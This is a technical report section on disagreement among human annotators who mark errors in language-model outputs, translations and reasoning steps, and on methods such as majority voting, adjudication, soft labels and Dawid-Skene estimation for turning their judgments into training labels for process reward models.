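The SemEval-2025 Task 3 competition asked teams to build systems that mark hallucinations in answers in 14 languages. The organisers' main labels covered any text that more than half of their annotators had marked. One team, Huang, He and colleagues (2025, *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3*), annotated the English validation set themselves to see how hard the task was. Team members' intersection over union with the official labels ranged from 0.37 to 0.48 and averaged 0.43. The team's best system reached 0.57.

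Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low human scores. The human annotators did not have the exact reference texts that the official annotators had used, and they may have followed different guidelines. One of the systems in the study scored 0.41 when it judged answers without looking anything up, and 0.46 or 0.55, depending on how it searched, when it could retrieve relevant text. The human average was close to the score without retrieval, which supports the first reason.

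The systems' higher score does not show that they were better at finding falsehoods. The best system used instructions that the team had optimised on the official labels, so it could pick up the official annotators' habits as well as their knowledge. Comparing with a merged label also differs from measuring agreement between two people, because merging removes marks that only one or a few annotators made.

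Shared guidelines do not guarantee high agreement either. In the study by Kasner and colleagues, seven co-authors who had written the guidelines together annotated the same 12 short reports, which language models had written from weather, football and mobile phone data. The average F1 between them was 0.444 on the stricter version of the measure, which requires the error types to match, and gamma was 0.399. Both figures are rough because there were only 12 texts.

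The researchers then used their own annotations to screen crowdworkers. To qualify, a worker needed an F1 above 0.5 with the researchers on five texts, which is higher than the researchers' average agreement with each other. Only 50 of 230 candidates passed. Those who passed may have been careful, but with only five texts, some may have passed because they shared the researchers' preferences or were lucky.

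Many of the qualified workers' marks were inaccurate. Kasner and colleagues checked 108 of them and judged 49 fully correct and 4 partly correct. Another 17 pointed to a real problem but gave it the wrong type, 31 were wrong and 7 were impossible to decide. Only one researcher judged each mark, and the researchers agreed only modestly with each other, so a second check might have produced different numbers. The check also covered only existing marks, so it did not measure how many errors the workers missed.

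### Errors in translations

Researchers who evaluate machine translation have used error spans for years, usually with professional annotators. In their leading method, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each error in a translation, gives it a type such as "mistranslation" or "grammar", and rates it as major or minor.

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had three professional translators who regularly did MQM work annotate each segment of news translated from Chinese into English and from English into German. The researchers measured agreement with a character-level F1 that ignores error types and gives half credit when two annotators mark the same character but rate its severity differently. Two translators working independently had an F1 of 0.31 to 0.32 for Chinese–English and 0.32 to 0.35 for English–German.

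A translator then reviewed each set of annotations without being told who had made it. Some translators reviewed their own earlier work and others a colleague's. They could delete, change or add marks.

| Per 100 existing marks | Own work, Chinese–English | Own work, English–German | Colleague's work, Chinese–English | Colleague's work, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81 | 83 | 62 | 67 |
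| Changed | 8 | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Deleted | 11 | 10 | 25 | 21 |
| Added | 30 | 41 | 59 | 55 |

When experienced professional translators reviewed their own error marks, they deleted few but added many. For Chinese–English, they kept 89 of every 100 original marks in some form and added 30 new ones, so on the first pass they had found about 75% of the errors they finally marked. For English–German, they had found about 69%.

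Oversights of this size explain only part of the disagreement. If two translators agreed completely about what was wrong but each missed a random 25% to 31% of the errors, the F1 between them would be about 0.7 (assuming errors of similar length). The actual F1 was less than half that. The translators must also have disagreed about which passages were errors, where the errors began and ended, or how serious they were.

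Review raised agreement between annotators. Riley and colleagues compared annotations that translators had reviewed themselves with reviewed annotations from two other people, so neither side had seen the other's marks. F1 increased to between 0.36 and 0.39. They conclude that review improves annotations, but part of the increase may be due to chance, because reviewed translations had more marks, and two people's marks overlap more by chance when they mark more text. If both sides went from marking 10% of the characters at random to marking 13%, their F1 would rise from 0.10 to 0.13. Annotators also agreed more often on which of two translations was better, which does support the conclusion.

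Reviewers sometimes accept marks that they should reject. In one document per language pair, Riley and colleagues added false marks, each labelling a random word or two as a major error. Reviewers left 13% of these marks unchanged in the Chinese–English document and 25% in the English–German one. Individual reviewers varied widely. The median reviewer left 9% and 14% unchanged, respectively, while one left 79%.

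A model's suggestions can lead annotators to mark the same errors. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had a model mark errors before the annotators began. The number of marks rose from 0.5 to 1.6 per segment, and annotators agreed more with each other and with their own earlier work. In most segments where the model had marked nothing, the annotators added nothing. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model found most of the errors, but it could also mean that people stopped looking. In the study by Riley and colleagues, translators who reviewed a model's marks marked roughly two new errors for every one the model had found.

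Zouhar and colleagues used Error Span Annotation, a simpler method in which annotators mark errors as major or minor without giving a type, then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues introduced the method in *Error Span Annotation* (2024) and tested it on English–German translations that professionals had already annotated with MQM. They hired two new groups to use the simpler method and a third to repeat the MQM annotation. All the counts below are for these translations.

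| Group | Method | Marks per segment | Share rated major |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bilingual annotators | Error Span Annotation | 0.45 | 37% |
| 10 translators | Error Span Annotation | 1.00 | 32% |
| 10 MQM professionals | MQM | 0.53 | 33% |
| Original MQM professionals | MQM | 3.37 | 33% |

The two MQM groups used the same method, but one marked more than six times as many errors. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different groups of people. It puts a ceiling on how well the two sets of marks could agree. Even if every mark from the smaller set had an exact partner in the larger one, F1 would be only

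$$\frac{2 \times 0.53}{0.53 + 3.37} \approx 0.27$$

Yet both methods rank 95% of pairs of translation systems in the same order as the original annotation. Each system's score is an average over about 156 segments, which is enough for even a group that marks few errors to tell a good system from a bad one. Ranking systems correctly is not enough for a dense reward, which has to distinguish the wrong words from the right ones within a single output.

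### Presence, type and position

One might expect agreement to fall as the question becomes more specific, from whether there is an error, to what type it is, to exactly where it is. The table collects the relevant results. The scales differ, so numbers are not directly comparable across columns.

| Study and people compared | Is there an error? | Which type? | Where? | Effect on the position score if neither marks anything |
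|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: two workers | 83% to 92% of units | | exact matches rare | |
| CH-Wang and colleagues: expert and merged labels of three | F1 0.55 to 0.89 | | span F1 0.40 to 0.84 | none |
| Mickus and colleagues: three annotators, outputs picked by a model | alpha 0.46 | alpha 0.41; 0.50 where all three found an error | intersection over union 0.42 | unspecified |
| Huang and colleagues: team members and official labels | | | intersection over union 0.43 | unspecified |
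| Kasner and colleagues: seven researchers | | | F1 0.44, types must match; gamma 0.40 | none on F1; gamma skips the text |
| Riley and colleagues: pairs of translators | | | character F1 0.31 to 0.35 | unspecified |

There is little evidence that people agree less on the type of an error than on whether there is one. Mickus and colleagues report an alpha of 0.41 for type and 0.46 for presence on the outputs picked by a model, but the 0.41 probably also reflects disagreement about whether there was an error. Alpha for type was 0.50 where all three annotators had found an error. Once people agree that something is wrong, naming the problem may not be very hard if the types are distinct.

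Agreeing on the type of error is harder when the types overlap. Kasner and colleagues asked annotators to separate "misleading" statements from "contradictory" and "not checkable" ones. When they checked the crowdworkers' marks, about a quarter of those that pointed to a real problem had the wrong type. Language models had trouble with these categories too. Among the models' marks that the researchers judged correct, 51% of the text overlapped with human marks, but only 24% did when the types had to match. Mickus and colleagues used more concrete types, and requiring them to match reduced overlap between people by about a quarter, from 0.42 to 0.31.

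People agree least on the exact position of the wrong words, as the results of Wu and colleagues show most directly. The results are more mixed when overlapping spans get partial credit. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the expert had a lower F1 for spans than for whole outputs on all three tasks. Compared with guessing, though, the expert did better on spans than on whole outputs for the restaurant descriptions.

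A low overlap score can also result from two different problems. Two annotators might have an F1 of 0.5 because they find the same errors but draw every boundary differently, or because they draw identical boundaries but share only half of their errors. The translation reviews by Riley and colleagues help distinguish these problems, because a reviewer who objects only to a boundary, a type or a severity can change the mark instead of deleting it. Reviewers changed 12% to 13% of a colleague's marks, deleted 21% to 25%, and added more than 50 for every 100 marks. Most of their corrections concerned whether there was an error at all, although they may have tolerated boundaries they would not have chosen themselves.

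CH-Wang and colleagues had the opposite impression, that annotators mostly saw the same errors but disagreed about where they began and ended. This may be because a restaurant description has only a handful of attributes to check against a list, while a translator has to decide whether each slightly awkward phrase is bad enough to mark. The type of disagreement matters when a project chooses the unit for its rewards. Converting spans to sentences, as Wu and colleagues did, removes most disagreements about boundaries, but the sentence labels will still conflict if one annotator missed the error or did not consider it one.

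## Why annotators disagree about where an error is

Two annotators may give different labels because one missed a mistake, or because both saw it but recorded it differently. Better instructions help most when both saw the mistake and do little for an annotator who missed it. They also cannot settle every question about what makes an answer good.

### Boundaries of spans and steps

Suppose an answer says that the Danube passes through Vienna and Prague, and annotators must mark the smallest span that has to change. One annotator would replace "Prague" with "Budapest", so they mark one word. Another would delete "and Prague", so they mark two. Both have followed the instructions, because the smallest span depends on the correction each has in mind.

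Worked examples can settle common cases like this one, but not every case. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by attaching rewards to larger units. They also asked workers to rewrite each answer with the marked errors corrected. Comparing two rewrites of the same answer could show whether different marks refer to the same error.

Even when a project fixes the step boundaries in advance, annotators can disagree about where an error is if the boundaries are badly placed. Language models commonly separate steps with blank lines, and Zheng and colleagues found that the models placed them inconsistently. Some solutions were split into many short, incomplete fragments, while others put several deductions in one paragraph.

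The way a solution is divided into steps can affect whether annotators agree on where the error is. One solution in ProcessBench looks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. Its third step correctly states that cosine is symmetric about 180°, then wrongly concludes that cos θ = cos(180° − θ). If the statement and the formula had been separate steps, one annotator might have marked the statement as the error because it led to the wrong formula, while another might have marked the formula itself. Because both are in one step, the annotators give the same label. Very long steps would produce even more agreement, but the "wrong" label would then also cover correct calculations.

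Zheng and colleagues made the steps comparable before labelling. They replaced every line break with a space, then had the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert blank lines between logically complete steps without changing the text. The model altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers removed solutions whose final answer had changed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, did something similar for long reasoning, where splitting at blank lines produces very many steps. They had language models re-split about 2,000 solutions by meaning, then trained another model on the results to write in well-formed steps from the start.

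Re-splitting removes disagreement caused by uneven steps without adding to annotators' work. But a reward model trained on the re-split steps will probably work best on text divided the same way, so developers may have to re-split new solutions too.

### Where an error begins

Consider this solution to the equation x² = 3x:

1. Suppose x is not 0.
2. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3.
3. So 3 is the only solution.

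Three annotators may all understand that the solution misses x = 0 and still disagree about where the error is. One may object to step 1 because it makes an assumption without giving a reason. Another may tolerate the assumption until step 2 relies on it. A third may say that both steps would be harmless if the solution went on to consider x = 0, so the first false statement is in step 3.

The error types that Zheng and colleagues listed for their annotators do not settle the disagreement, because they include unwarranted assumptions, invalid deductions and missing conditions, and each annotator could cite one in support. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which covers 237 solutions to physics problems, defines the first error more narrowly as the earliest step that makes a false claim about the problem, the relevant physics or mathematics, or the solution's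 own earlier reasoning. This definition points to step 3.

Under the same rule, a plausible claim is not an error just because the solution omits its proof, but Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification as an error if it affects the solution's validity. A step with a gap in its argument could be labeled correct in one dataset and wrong in the other, even if both sets of annotators followed their instructions. Developers who combine such datasets introduce disagreement that neither project would have measured.

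In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators chose the same step 43% of the time and came within one step of each other 64% of the time, so more than a third of their disagreements were between neighbouring steps. This is consistent with people often seeing the same mistake but blaming different steps, although some near misses would occur by chance.

A solution can also contain a false statement that has little to do with its wrong answer. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which step 2 has a body falling from a height of 2R instead of the R given in the problem. The solution then uses 2R consistently, but a separate mistake in step 7 determines the numerical answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked for the first false step, which here is step 2, because deciding which mistake caused the wrong answer would require a second, less reliable judgment.

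People who study failed agents usually want to find the cause of the failure. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, call a step decisive if replacing it, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned failure into success. Their annotators looked for the earliest such step in 102 failed attempts at coding tasks. Taken literally, this definition often picks too early a step, because a good enough first action could make almost any attempt succeed, so annotators still have to decide which actions were mistakes.

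Wang and colleagues tested 30 of the labels by correcting the chosen step and letting the agent continue, and the agent succeeded all 30 times. They acknowledge that this does not prove the step was the only cause of the failure. When two annotators chose different steps, correcting each step separately would show whether either correction was enough for the agent to succeed.

Two labels can differ without conflicting if they mark different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares the origin of a failure, meaning the earliest deviation that led to it, with the decisive step that people marked in an older dataset. The two count as disagreeing only if the origin comes after the decisive step. In *CUADebug* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, researchers briefed annotators on the difference between the final symptom and the earliest mistake that caused it. If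 an agent opens the wrong file at step 3 and an error message appears at step 9, the label belongs at step 3.

Clear instructions can remove much of this disagreement, because annotators can all follow the same convention on whether to mark the first false step or the cause. Annotators find it harder to agree when several mistakes contribute to a failure. Those for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) had to pick the most severe mistake. Those for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had to pick the earliest responsible mistake, but in some coding attempts all three annotators chose different steps.

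Omissions have no location, so Pandit and colleagues told annotators to mark the last step if the whole proof misses a case. If an intermediate result misses one, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it. In their example, a proof about all real numbers treats positive and negative numbers separately, but proves the positive case only for integers. The label goes on the step that concludes the positive case. (The proof also leaves out zero, which the instructions do not mention.)

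Wu and colleagues assigned omissions to the whole answer, but they also had workers mark the sentences in the source passages that contained the missing information. Of these sentences, 31% contained part of the answer itself, 42% major background and 27% minor background. Researchers can use such marks to check whether two workers had the same omission in mind.

### What counts after the first error

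After its false formula, the cosine solution correctly states that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, but it should never have reached −28°. The right answer is 152. Whether the statement about cosines counts as a correct step depends on whether annotators judge it on its own or as part of the solution. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in logic problems, where a model drops a pair of brackets and then correctly evaluates the wrong expression. The paper's dataset leaves out every step after the first incorrect one.

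Suppose the pencil solution from the beginning of this report noticed its own mistake:

1. The school has 6 × 14 = 84 pencils.
2. After giving 20 away, it has 84 − 20 = 54.
3. Each class gets 54 ÷ 2 = 27.
4. Checking step 2, 84 − 20 is actually 64.
5. So each class gets 64 ÷ 2 = 32.

Annotators who agree on every fact can still produce four sets of labels:

| Rule | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
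|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | right | wrong | none | none | none |
| Judge each step on its own | right | wrong | right | right | right |
| Reject steps that build on an error | right | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Reject everything from the first error on | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Zheng and colleagues stopped labelling at the first error because they considered the correctness of later steps debatable, and Gadetsky and colleagues gave the same reason in 2026. Lightman and colleagues stopped there for two other reasons. They wanted a fair comparison with outcome reward models, and this way the PRM got only one extra piece of information about a wrong solution, the location of its first mistake. Stopping there also kept labelling costs down, since anyone who checks a solution without relying on its final answer has to find the first mistake anyway.

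Pandit and colleagues reject steps that build on an error. If one step says that 1 + 1 = 3 and the next adds 5 to get 8, both steps count as wrong. Yang and colleagues do the same, but explicitly accept a later step if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. They had a language model apply these rules, though human annotators could use them too.

Uesato and colleagues used the last rule in the table to turn first-error labels into step labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) gets the same pattern by labeling each step according to whether the solution *so far* contains an error, so nobody has to decide whether step 3 is right by itself.

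Any of these rules can remove most of the disagreement about later steps if everyone follows it. Stopping at the first error is the simplest, but it discards later corrections, such as step 4, and any second, unrelated mistake. Yang and colleagues argue that this loss matters more for models that reason at length, because they often go back and correct themselves.

Labelling only the first error in a solution can leave out many incorrect steps. Pandit and colleagues labelled 780 of 1,860 steps incorrect. Their published accuracy figures imply that 158 of their 200 solutions contained an error, so 622 of the incorrect steps came after the first one and would have been left out. It is unclear how much new information those 622 steps contain, because the labels do not distinguish new mistakes from those carried over from earlier steps.

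Labelling the steps after an error also gives annotators more to disagree about, because they have to decide whether each of those steps depends on the error. This can be difficult if a solution changes its approach but keeps some earlier results.

### Guesses that a solution later withdraws

Lightman and colleagues print a solution to the problem of finding an odd number t, between 0 and 23, such that t × (t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. After some trial and error, one step gives 4 as a possible value. The solution then rejects 4 because it is not odd and reaches 17, which is correct. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the step that proposed 4 was wrong.

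Under Wang and colleagues' guideline, a step is an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction. A wrong hypothesis does not count while the agent is still exploring several. The step in this solution would therefore not count as an error, because the solution drops 4 immediately.

Yeadon and colleagues also allow exploration, but they count a false claim made while exploring as an error, even if the solution later repairs it. Their rule doesn't clearly settle this example, because 4 meets the condition about the remainder and fails only the requirement to be odd. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a language model should label a step incorrect if later reasoning corrected a flaw in it. This step would probably be labeled incorrect under that rule.

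Yeadon and colleagues wrote their rule because exploration was the largest source of disagreement when they discussed their pilot study with annotators. A rule is easier to apply if it refers to something visible in the text. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators treat searches with different keywords as exploration, but if an agent repeats a failed search or an equivalent one, they mark every repeat as contributing to the agent's failure.

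Wang and colleagues' rule suits finding out why an attempt failed, but it would be harder to use for training a PRM. Annotators may need to read ahead to learn whether the agent had settled on an idea, while a PRM scores a step using only that step and the text before it. Two identical steps could therefore get different labels if one agent later dropped the idea and the other kept it. Yeadon and colleagues' rule largely avoids this problem, but it would penalise a model even for mistakes it later catches.

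### How bad a step has to be

A step can be correct and still contribute nothing. Lightman and colleagues introduced their "neutral" label partly to put off deciding how to treat doubtful steps. They later tried counting neutral steps as right and as wrong, and combined the step scores by multiplying them or taking the lowest. The table shows how often the PRM then picked a solution with the correct answer out of 1,860 candidates.

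| Neutral steps count as | Multiply the scores | Take the lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| right | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| wrong | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The largest difference is 0.8 percentage points, or 4 of the 500 test problems. Disagreement about neutral steps therefore seems to matter little for this kind of selection. That isn't surprising, because the test checks only the final answer, and a useless but correct step does not make the answer wrong. All four results come from a PRM trained with three labels, so they do not show what would have happened if annotators had to choose between two.

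Neutral steps could matter more if developers rewarded a language model for writing them. In the first phase of data collection, each solution continued from a random positive step, or from a neutral one if no candidate was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made hardly any progress.

Annotators also disagree about how serious a flaw must be before they mark it. Pandit and colleagues asked annotators to record every error, however minor. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), annotators separate fatal errors, which invalidate a proof, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation or a small missing justification. They record the first fatal error and any recoverable ones before it, and flag uncertain cases for discussion. Recording severity separately lets developers choose a threshold later, but annotators still have to judge whether a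 missing justification is small enough to count as recoverable.

Instructions can sometimes replace a question of taste with one that annotators can check. Many proofs contain the phrase "follows by a similar argument" for a second case, which one reader may find acceptable and another lazy. Pandit and colleagues told annotators to verify that the earlier argument carries over, and to treat the step as correct if it does.

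### Missed errors

Lightman and colleagues give an example of a mistake that fooled their PRM and could easily fool a person. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The mistake is to count only five ways for them to exchange balls of the same colour, one for each colour. Once Alice's ball is in Bob's bag, he has two balls of that colour and can return either, so there are ten ways.

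When one annotator catches an error that another misses, more time, more expertise or a second look might help. Clearer definitions would not, because the annotators are not interpreting the error differently. Pandit and colleagues let annotators use the internet, mathematical software and language models. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, three annotators spent 84 hours in total and sometimes had to visit the websites an agent had used to learn whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

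A reference answer helps only if it is right. Of the 99 physics questions that Yeadon and colleagues examined closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. An annotator who trusts such an answer will disagree with one who checks the physics, and the more careful annotator may appear the unreliable one.

### Telling slips from lasting differences

The simplest way to detect a slip is to ask the same person again after they have had time to forget their answer. If they change it, the first label was probably a slip or a guess. If two annotators who disagree both repeat their original answers, either they interpret the question differently or one of them has a lasting misunderstanding, and their written reasons can help show which.

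Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of short texts according to whether one text makes the other true, makes it false or leaves the matter open. They could choose more than one label and gave a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason supported its label, without being told who had written it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

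Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, but 38% of the pairs had at least one label that was an error by this standard. Removing the rejected labels raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Errors therefore explained part of the disagreement, but much of it remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per pair. The researchers took the texts from a collection that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so these figures do not show how common errors or disagreement are in ordinary data.

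In one pair, the first text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator called the second text false because the first mentions cents, not dollars. A month later, the same annotator rejected this reason, but two of the other three annotators accepted it, so a majority of those three would have kept the label.

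This method has weaknesses too. Annotators saw everyone's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague persuaded them. Annotators who misunderstand something the same way in both rounds will also approve their own wrong label. Asking for a fresh label before showing the other annotators' reasons would address the first weakness but not the second.

Written reasons are especially useful for locating errors. If the three annotators of x² = 3x all wrote "misses x = 0", a researcher would see that they had found the same mistake, even though they marked different steps. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* wrote down their reasons so that researchers could check disagreements against the evidence. Annotators for *CUADebug* also recorded what the agent should have done.

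A project can then have someone adjudicate by examining the disputed cases and choosing a label for each. The adjudicator should not simply defer to one side. Wang and colleagues had a third expert label the unresolved cases independently before joining the discussion. Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from language models, and the lead author settled the differences without seeing whether a physicist or a model had proposed each label. But adjudication can produce a single label even where two are defensible.

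### When different labels are legitimate

Weber-Genzel and colleagues use the term "human label variation", which their co-author Barbara Plank introduced in 2022, for cases in which people choose different labels for valid reasons. They cite an earlier project that collected 100 judgments on each of about 3,000 items and found that disagreement persisted on most of them. If disagreement came only from occasional mistakes, a clear majority should emerge as more people answer.

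The argument applies well to relevance and usefulness. In an answer about the Danube, a sentence on river cruises may help a tourist but distract a student writing about geography. Specifying the reader in the instructions could make annotators agree, but the labels would then reflect only that reader's needs.

Even technical questions can have more than one defensible answer. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed a physics problem about metal fatigue that requires assuming a standard number of load cycles. The reference answer uses ten million, but one million is an equally common choice. They dropped the problem because a solution that used one million would have been marked wrong regardless of its reasoning.

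The argument is much weaker when a fact settles the matter. For example, the Danube does not pass through Prague, so an annotator who marks the claim that it does as correct is wrong. In mathematics, people can reasonably prefer different rules about where an error begins or how to treat later steps, but once a project has chosen its rules, they rarely allow two right answers.

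## Turning several judgments into one training label

The training loss for a PRM takes one number per step, so a project with several annotators has to turn their judgments into one target. If two of three annotators call a step right, the target could be "right", two-thirds, or the verdict of a fourth person. The project could also drop the step.

### Majority vote

The simplest rule is to use the label that most annotators chose. Tyen and colleagues settled disagreements about their puzzles this way, though their annotators agreed so often that the vote rarely mattered. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the accuracy of a vote between two labels by $2N+1$ annotators, each of whom is right with probability $p$ and errs independently:

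$$q = \sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}\,p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

Here $i$ is the number of wrong votes. If each annotator errs on 10% of steps, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, because exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027 and all three err with probability 0.001. Five annotators reduce this to 0.9%. If each annotator errs on 30% of steps, the vote is wrong 21.6% of the time with three annotators and 16.3% with five.

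Majority voting makes labels worse on steps that annotators usually misjudge. Suppose each annotator passes almost every correct step but catches a certain subtle error only 40% of the time. A majority of three catches it 35% of the time, and a majority of five 32%. These annotators could judge 95% of all steps correctly, because most steps are correct, and voting would still make that error more likely to be missed.

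A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator. If three annotators are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, their majority is right 91% of the time. The project would get more accurate labels by using the third annotator alone, if it knew which annotator was the most accurate.

Merging also makes labels more reproducible. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between merged labels from two separate panels of $k$ people. They recommend reporting it alongside agreement between individuals, since models train on the merged labels. When the merged label is a mean, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts its reliability $r_k$ from that of a single annotator, $r_1$:

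$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

Under the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.41 for one annotator rises to about 0.68 (1.23/1.82) for the mean of three, and passing 0.80 takes six annotators. Wong and Paritosh checked the formula on ratings of how similar two words are. Reliability was 0.59 for one rater and 0.95 for the mean of 13, as the formula predicts. They know of no equivalent formula for majority votes on yes-or-no labels, so a project that uses majority votes has to measure reliability by comparing two panels, or simulate the panels by resampling its annotators' labels.

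Both calculations can mislead if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose each annotator still mislabels 10% of steps, but half of those errors are on steps that every annotator gets wrong, and the other half are independent.

| | All errors independent | Half of each annotator's errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Two annotators agree | 82% | 91% |
| Majority of three is wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
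| Two panels of three agree | 95% | 98% |

Shared mistakes raise agreement between individual annotators and between panels, but they also double the number of wrong labels after the vote. Adding annotators can't bring the error rate below 5%. The Spearman–Brown formula would still predict reliability close to 1 for a large panel, because another panel from the same pool would repeat the same mistakes.

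*KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), which simulates people annotating images, reports that consensus falls when groups of annotators follow different conventions. If annotators disagree about where an error in a solution begins, a majority vote of three follows whichever convention two of them happen to share, so the training labels switch between conventions from one solution to the next.

### Extra annotators, adjudication and discarding

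Zheng and colleagues added experts until three agreed. With only two possible labels, this rule always gives the same result as a majority vote of five. If each expert errs independently 10% of the time, it needs only 3.3 experts on average, because the first three agree on 73% of items. First-error labels have more than two possible values, so even five experts may not produce three matching answers.

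When annotators disagree, a project can send the item to an adjudicator. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, a senior researcher chose the label when three annotators all differed, which happened for 4.2% of items. An adjudicator may know more than the annotators, but the final label is one person's judgment. Agreement among the annotators does not measure the reliability of that judgment.

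The hardest labels depend most on the adjudicator. In the physics dataset by Yeadon and colleagues, the lead author decided the labels of 42 of the 237 solutions as adjudicator, including 16 of the 24 that reached a right answer through faulty reasoning. A second expert independently adjudicating a sample would show how far these labels depend on one person.

If Yeadon and colleagues had discarded those 42 solutions instead, they would have lost two-thirds of the solutions with hidden errors but only 12% of the others. The remaining solutions would have given a reward model few examples of the errors that checking the final answer cannot reveal.

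Discarding disputed items makes the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose three annotators judge each step, their errors are independent, and each is wrong 2% of the time on the 80% of steps that are easy and 40% of the time on the 20% that are hard.

| | Majority vote on every step | Keep only unanimous steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps kept | 100% | 81% |
| Wrong labels among them | 7.1% | 1.6% |
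| Hard steps among them | 20% | 7% |
| Wrong labels among the hard steps | 35% | 23% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing hard steps. The hard steps that remain are still mislabeled almost a quarter of the time, because all three annotators can make the same mistake by chance.

Discarding disputed items from the test data hides the loss. A reward model that is always right about easy steps and guesses on hard ones is right 90% of the time overall but would score about 97% on unanimous steps. ProcessBench leaves out about 30% of the solutions its experts judged, so it may overstate how well a PRM handles ordinary solutions of the same kind. Keeping disputed items in a separate part of the test set would at least show how many there are and what they look like.

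### Soft labels and annotators' error rates

A soft label preserves disagreement among annotators. If two of three annotators call a step right, its target $c_i$ in the PRM's loss becomes 2/3, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the step a probability of 2/3. If the training software accepts only definite labels, developers can use weighted copies of the step, one for each label.

The share of votes is a sensible target when people legitimately disagree, for example about relevance. When a question has one right answer, the share can understate how strongly the votes support the majority answer. If right and wrong steps are equally common and annotators err independently 10% of the time, a step with two votes for "right" and one for "wrong" has a 0.9 probability of being right. If 90% of steps are right, the probability is 0.99. Using the vote share of 0.67 as the target would train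 the reward model to assign too low a probability.

These probabilities depend on how often annotators err, which is usually unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979) proposed a way to estimate it from the labels themselves. Their algorithm estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator, a table of how often that annotator gives each label to items of each true type. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) describes the model and builds on it.

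1. Give each item $i$ a provisional probability $T_{ik}$ of having true label $k$, usually the share of annotators who chose $k$.
2. Treat these probabilities as correct and estimate how often annotator $a$ gives label $s$ to items whose true label is $k$:

$$\pi^{(a)}_{ks}=\frac{\sum_i T_{ik}\,\mathbb{1}(z_{ia}=s)}{\sum_i T_{ik}}$$

Here $z_{ia}$ is the label that $a$ gave item $i$, and the sums cover the items $a$ labelled. The average of $T_{ik}$ estimates the overall frequency $q_k$ of each true label.

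3. Treat the error rates as correct and recalculate the probabilities:

$$T_{ik}=\frac{q_k\prod_a \pi^{(a)}_{k\,z_{ia}}}{\sum_{k'} q_{k'}\prod_a \pi^{(a)}_{k'z_{ia}}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change. Use the most probable label for each item, or use the probabilities as soft labels.

Suppose the algorithm finds that 10% of steps are wrong, that Ana catches 90% of them, and that Ben and Cara each catch 40%. All three wrongly flag 2% of correct steps. If only Ana flags a step, the probability that it is wrong is

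$$\frac{0.1\times0.9\times0.6\times0.6}{0.1\times0.9\times0.6\times0.6+0.9\times0.02\times0.98\times0.98}\approx0.65$$

so her judgment outweighs the other two. If only Ben flags it, the probability is 0.12. A majority vote would call the step right in both cases.

Khetan and colleagues tested the method on photographs in which about nine people had marked the objects they saw. An image classifier trained on majority votes had an F1 of 0.433, compared with 0.447 when trained on labels from Dawid and Skene's algorithm and 0.512 when trained on the dataset's final, corrected labels. The algorithm therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between majority votes and corrected labels. In their simulations, training on probabilities also gave better results than training on the single most likely label.

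Estimates of annotator reliability become less useful when fewer people label each item. With one annotator per item, the provisional labels are that annotator's own labels, so the algorithm rates every annotator as perfectly accurate. Khetan and colleagues avoid this by training a model on the raw labels and using its predictions as the provisional truth. This can expose careless annotators, but annotators who catch errors the model has not learned to recognise will also appear unreliable.

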